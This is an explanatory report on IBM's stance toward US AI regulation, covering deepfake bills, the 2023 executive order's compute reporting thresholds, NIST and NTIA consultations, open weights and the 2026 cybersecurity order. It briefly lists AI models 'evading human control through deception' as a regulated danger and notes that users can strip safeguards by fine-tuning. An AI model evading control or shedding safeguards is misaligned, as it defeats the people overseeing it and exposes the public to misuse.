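- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned certain deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. IBM called for its passage in a statement that BSA (2024), a software trade group, published that April. Companies were still urging Congress to pass it in December, in Business for America's *Letter to Congress on Election AI Legislation* (2024).
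- The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act won IBM's endorsement in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *IBM calls for stricter regulatory posture on deepfakes* (2024). Congress passed a different law on the same problem, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in 2025.
- The NO FAKES Act would protect people against digital replicas of their voice or likeness that others make without consent. IBM welcomed a draft in December 2023, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn listed it among the 2024 bill's supporters, with OpenAI and Disney. The sponsors introduced a new version on 20 May 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee has advanced the bill, according to the AMA, the American Medical Association.

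IBM's approach suits deepfakes well, because the law can prohibit a harmful use without deciding who may build an image generator. The NO FAKES Act fits less well with Montgomery's position on enforcement, since it would let people sue over replicas of themselves. In its paper on deepfakes, IBM also called for holding platforms accountable, but only if they "knowingly disseminate" unauthorised content.

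### What IBM has said since

IBM kept the first tenet in its later testimony but put less weight on the second. David Cox, vice president for AI models at IBM Research, told a Senate Banking subcommittee in July 2025 that IBM's practice of trying AI tools on itself first had helped it gain about $3.5 billion in productivity over two years (Cox, 2025).

In September, David Cox gave a House Financial Services subcommittee IBM's recommendations for the law. In *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* (Cox, 2025), he argued that an AI model that summarises company filings should face different rules from one that trades autonomously. He said that regulators should use their existing powers over specific uses and that Congress should not put open-source models at a disadvantage. He also asked for transparency requirements that would let companies and regulators test a model and find out which decisions it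 had influenced.

Cox did not mention liability in his testimony. He suggested that the most consequential risk of AI might be underuse and warned against "overly burdensome regulation", whereas Krishna had urged Congress in 2023 to "enact smart regulation now". Some of the difference may come from the setting, because regulators already supervise banks closely and their existing powers go further in banking than elsewhere.

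Krishna still wanted federal legislation in October 2025 but was vague about its content. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), he regretted the failure of Senator Ted Cruz's proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws. When the reporters asked which federal rules he wanted, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection. In 2023 IBM had asked Congress to override state laws as part of a package that included mandatory impact assessments. A moratorium alone would have restrained the states without creating any of the package's duties.

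Krishna's comments in 2026 were public statements, not testimony. In May he told Fox Business that banking regulators had not treated AI as a different technology and had always intended to regulate the use case (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*). On 2 June he welcomed President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity (Krishna, 2026, *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*).

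He then told Axios that the order had found the right balance, with "light guardrails" that let the government step in when it has some evidence that "something may be too dangerous", according to CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*. He did not specify whether "something" meant a use or a model. If it includes an undeployed model, Krishna was endorsing a government power that is hard to reconcile with his 2023 tenets.

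## IBM and the October 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the Senate forums were still under way. It required developers of very large models to report on them to the government whatever the models were for, which was the sort of model-based rule IBM had argued against. But the order did not require them to get a licence, and many of its other provisions required federal agencies to write guidance, study questions or manage their own use of AI. Krishna attended the White House event for the order and praised it.

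### What developers had to report

The order focused mainly on dual-use foundation models. It defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, have many possible applications, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

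The order told the Commerce Secretary to collect three kinds of information from developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protect it from attack
- who holds the model weights, and how they guard them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did in response

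Commerce was also supposed to decide which models these duties covered. Until it did, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The definition concerned dangerous abilities, but the interim test was based on the amount of computation used in training. This test is practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody can test the model's abilities.

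### How far below the line IBM was

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

IBM reported 2.5 trillion training tokens for Granite in its 2024 transparency submission. If we take 13 billion parameters as an illustrative size, the sum is:

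6 × (13 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 1/500 of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model trained on the same amount of data would need almost 7 trillion parameters to reach that threshold. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take 11 or 12 days to reach the model threshold and about half an hour to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

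The same model would have been at nearly twice the lower threshold if its developer had trained it mainly on biological sequences. That part of the rule is slightly closer to IBM's view, since training on such data gives some indication of what a model is for.

IBM had more reason to pay attention to the order as a cloud company. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. IBM rents out computing power, so such a rule could apply to it even if it never built a large model.

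### Krishna's response

IBM could easily welcome the order's provisions on government purchasing. Krishna called them "critical" because the government's "massive purchasing power can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". BigDATAwire (2023) reported that he described the order as a message that AI used by the US government "will be responsible AI". Procurement rules fit precision regulation well because they govern how one very large deployer uses AI. They could also help IBM sell its governance toolkit.

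Krishna accepted the reporting duty too. Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023) recounts a CNBC interview in which he said he had no concerns about sharing IBM's test results with the federal government. He worried, however, that officials might put them in a public database and reveal companies' "secret recipes". He hoped to persuade NIST or the Commerce Department to allow confidentiality.

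This is weak evidence that Krishna had become more favorable to model-based rules. He could have objected in principle to a duty that applied regardless of how a model was used, but he objected only to public disclosure. However, IBM's models were far below the threshold, so the duty would have required little or nothing of the company, and Montgomery had already asked Congress to make developers disclose how their models perform.

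In the same interview he went further, calling for legislation to make companies "legally liable for what our models do", and explained that this meant people could sue them. That is hard to reconcile with Montgomery's opposition in June to a private right of action.

### Danger before use

The case for model-based rules is that a general model can be dangerous before anyone has picked a use for it. A developer might train a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, then keep the weights on a badly protected server. A rule about deployment wouldn't require the developer to test the model or secure the server, because nobody has deployed the model. If a thief copies the weights, the damage may be impossible to undo. The order asked developers about both testing and security.

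Publishing the weights creates the same difficulty as theft. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that developers who release weights cannot take them back or see how people use them. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further and then share the modified model. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to evade control by any one party. A check on a model like that can prevent misuse only if it comes before release, when there may be no deployer to regulate.

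A restaurant guide that builds a chatbot can't reasonably test whether it helps with bioweapons, and it would be wasteful for thousands of deployers to try. The think tank IAPS recommended giving outside evaluators enough access, independence and resources to examine models properly, particularly dual-use ones, in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*.

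IBM gave its fullest reply in *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), after the order had been revoked. IBM conceded that new rules for foundation models "may be warranted at some point", but thought the consequences of an imprecise rule too serious to risk "untested solutions". It also argued that there was no good evidence of the risks of open weights, and cited a 2024 RAND report as showing that leading models gave would-be biological attackers nothing they couldn't find through Google. IBM argued that openness helps safety research, too. Its example was "self-destructing models", a technique intended to make models harder to adapt to harmful tasks, which researchers needed open weights to develop.

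The RAND finding covered only the models of its time and one kind of attack. It doesn't show what later models can do, and the threshold of 10^26 operations was aimed largely at later models. IBM's appeal to missing evidence is a reasonable argument against a ban or a licence, but a poor one against reporting. If the government knows too little about dangerous capabilities, developers' test results are an obvious first source of information.

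### IBM's comments to NIST

The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce guidance on generative AI, secure software development, evaluation and red-teaming. Developers of models above the threshold had to report how those models performed in red-team tests based on this guidance, so NIST's technical choices could affect what developers were legally required to report.

NIST (2023) asked the public for advice in December. Some of its questions were close to IBM's usual concerns, such as how developers, deployers and end users should divide the work of managing risk, and what happens when one company refines another's model. NIST also asked whether red teams should examine models, systems or deployments. This is much the same dispute as that over use-based and model-based rules. Testing a model can reveal that it writes malicious code, but a tester has to examine a bank's finished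 credit system to learn whether it rejects qualified applicants.

IBM filed a comment on 1 February 2024, a day before the deadline, according to the list that NIST published.

IBM had given NIST its views before ChatGPT existed, when the agency was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. IBM (2021) wrote that because AI is versatile, "many of the most significant risks are use-case dependent", which allows that some are not. IBM added that some risks appear so far downstream that developers have trouble managing them early on. It also warned that companies' roles vary widely. One firm might build a whole system while another combines tools from several vendors, and either the original developer or a later user might be the right one to test for bias.

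In April 2022, commenting on NIST's first draft, IBM (2022) made three requests:

1. Count the size of a harm as well as its likelihood when defining risk.
2. Adopt the terms "provider" and "owner" from IBM's 2020 paper.
3. Separate the risks an organisation is accountable for from broader risks to society, and treat the latter as outside the framework's scope.

IBM acknowledged that companies would not always fit the two labels. Its third request has held up less well, because some risks fall on both sides of the distinction IBM drew. If a stranger uses a model to help make a pathogen, the risk is to society as a whole, but the developer can test for it. The executive order later directed NIST to work on this kind of danger.

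NIST published four drafts under the order in April 2024 and took comments on them until 2 June (NIST 2024). IBM commented on at least two. NIST (2024) lists an IBM comment of 31 May on the secure software development draft, and NIST also lists one of 2 June on the generative AI profile, which adapts NIST's risk framework to generative models.

In *IBM to NIST*, Livesay (2024) reported that IBM wanted "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers" on secure software. IBM had been making the same request since 2020, and the case for it is strong in security. If a bank adapts a Granite model, IBM is the one that can check the original training data for tampering, while the bank has to secure the application it builds. If guidance assigns both tasks to "organisations", each company may assume that the other has done them.

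NIST released the final version, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July, eight weeks after IBM commented. It also published the final generative AI profile that month. IBM prefers such guidance to binding rules, but its filings did not lead to that choice, because the order had asked NIST for guidance before IBM filed anything.

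IBM also belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that NIST brought together to work on AI safety. Membership gave IBM another way to advise NIST, but it isn't evidence that NIST took IBM's advice.

### Open weights and audits

IBM had more at stake in the inquiry into open-weight models, because it publishes such models and offers them to clients. The order called for a public consultation on dual-use models with widely available weights, and NTIA invited comments until 27 March 2024. IBM recommended preserving the benefits of open innovation for safety, national competitiveness and transparency, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

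IBM also had an ally in the AI Alliance, which it had launched with Meta in December 2023. The Alliance asked for regulation shaped by independent research on marginal risk, the additional risk from open models compared with closed models and other existing technology. For example, if an open model explains how to make a poison, but a closed chatbot or a library book explains it just as well, the marginal risk is small.

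NTIA adopted a marginal-risk approach. In July 2024 it concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. This gave IBM the immediate result it wanted, but NTIA also proposed monitoring models' capabilities and perhaps requiring audits and disclosures from developers of dual-use models, which is a model-based approach.

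NTIA counted 332 comments on the inquiry, and IBM's effect on the outcome would be hard to isolate. Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce were among the many that defended open models. Databricks, a data and AI company, argued for a purer form of use-based rules than IBM did, judging by the summary of IBM's comment. Databricks wanted obligations to fall mainly on deployers and open weights to be allowed even for the most advanced models.

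IBM later made NTIA's conclusion sound firmer than it was. In its 2025 filing, IBM quoted the report as finding that "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". It omitted the conclusion's last three words, "at this time", although NTIA had expressly left open the possibility of future restrictions. The AI Alliance had included those words when it welcomed the report in 2024.

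NTIA was less helpful to IBM on audits. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024, grew out of a request for comment that predated the order. The report recommended that agencies require, as needed, independent evaluations of "high-risk AI model classes and systems", in some cases before release. NTIA wanted to judge the risk to rights and safety partly by how people deploy and use a system, which matches precision regulation. But it wanted outside evaluators to check systems, while Montgomery had wanted companies to attest to their own tests.

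If an agency acted on NTIA's recommendation, an outside evaluator might have to examine the bank's credit system before the bank could use it. This would cost more than having the bank test the system itself, but a bank that does its own testing has an interest in the system passing.

### A "permissive regulatory regime"

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. His administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Montgomery signed IBM's reply on 28 February and wrote that a "permissive regulatory regime" would bring innovation and prosperity. IBM still wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, but asked for weaker duties than it had in 2023.

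| Subject | IBM in May and June 2023 | IBM in February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Checks on those assessments | Companies attest to their own tests | Companies are open about their own tests, and Congress does not mandate outside audits |
| Training data | Developers must disclose it | Disclosure is a possible requirement, but IBM also suggests incentives |
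| State AI laws | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, as a near-term priority |

The first row shows the most important change. The mandatory assessment was the firmest part of Montgomery's testimony. Without it, the bank could decide for itself whether to look for bias, though discrimination law would still apply to its decisions.

Precision regulation mainly concerns where rules should apply and implies very little about how strict they should be. IBM could therefore present both a mandatory assessment and a voluntary one as risk-based regulation under the same principle. IBM probably adjusted its requests to suit the new administration, which had just revoked its predecessor's AI order. That would also explain the tone, though IBM may simply have become more worried about state laws, which it said could "wreak havoc" on the industry.

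IBM wanted to keep some policies from the previous years. It asked the administration to have NIST continue promoting voluntary standards, including the AI Risk Management Framework. It also asked for shared computing and data for smaller developers. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Mistral and the research organisation MITRE also wanted more open-source resources.

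In the filing, IBM wanted export controls to cover hardware but not model weights, and it suggested limiting how many AI chips certain countries could run in parallel in one data centre or region. This proposal fits poorly with the rest of the filing because it would limit computing capacity regardless of how it is used. The 2023 order also used computing capacity to decide which clusters companies must report, but IBM's limit would apply abroad and would restrict the hardware rather than only require reporting.

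### Trump's order of June 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which, like Biden's order, singles out models by their capabilities. It calls for testing those capabilities directly, whereas Biden's order used computation as a stand-in for dangerous capability. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether an AI system is a "covered frontier model", based on its cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency makes the formal decision, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

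In his statement welcoming the order, Krishna wrote that securing AI and the open-source software society depends on was essential to trust. Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026) reported his support the next day. The order applies its test to models, whatever Krishna meant by "something" too dangerous.

Krishna had already come close to accepting this in May, when Fox Business asked him about the government reviewing AI models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. He said such reviews would serve everyone well if officials reached a judgement "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the country in the AI race. A quick review is not necessarily a licence, so he could support such reviews and still oppose licensing. But here he objected to delay, whereas in 2023 he had objected to regulating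 the technology itself.
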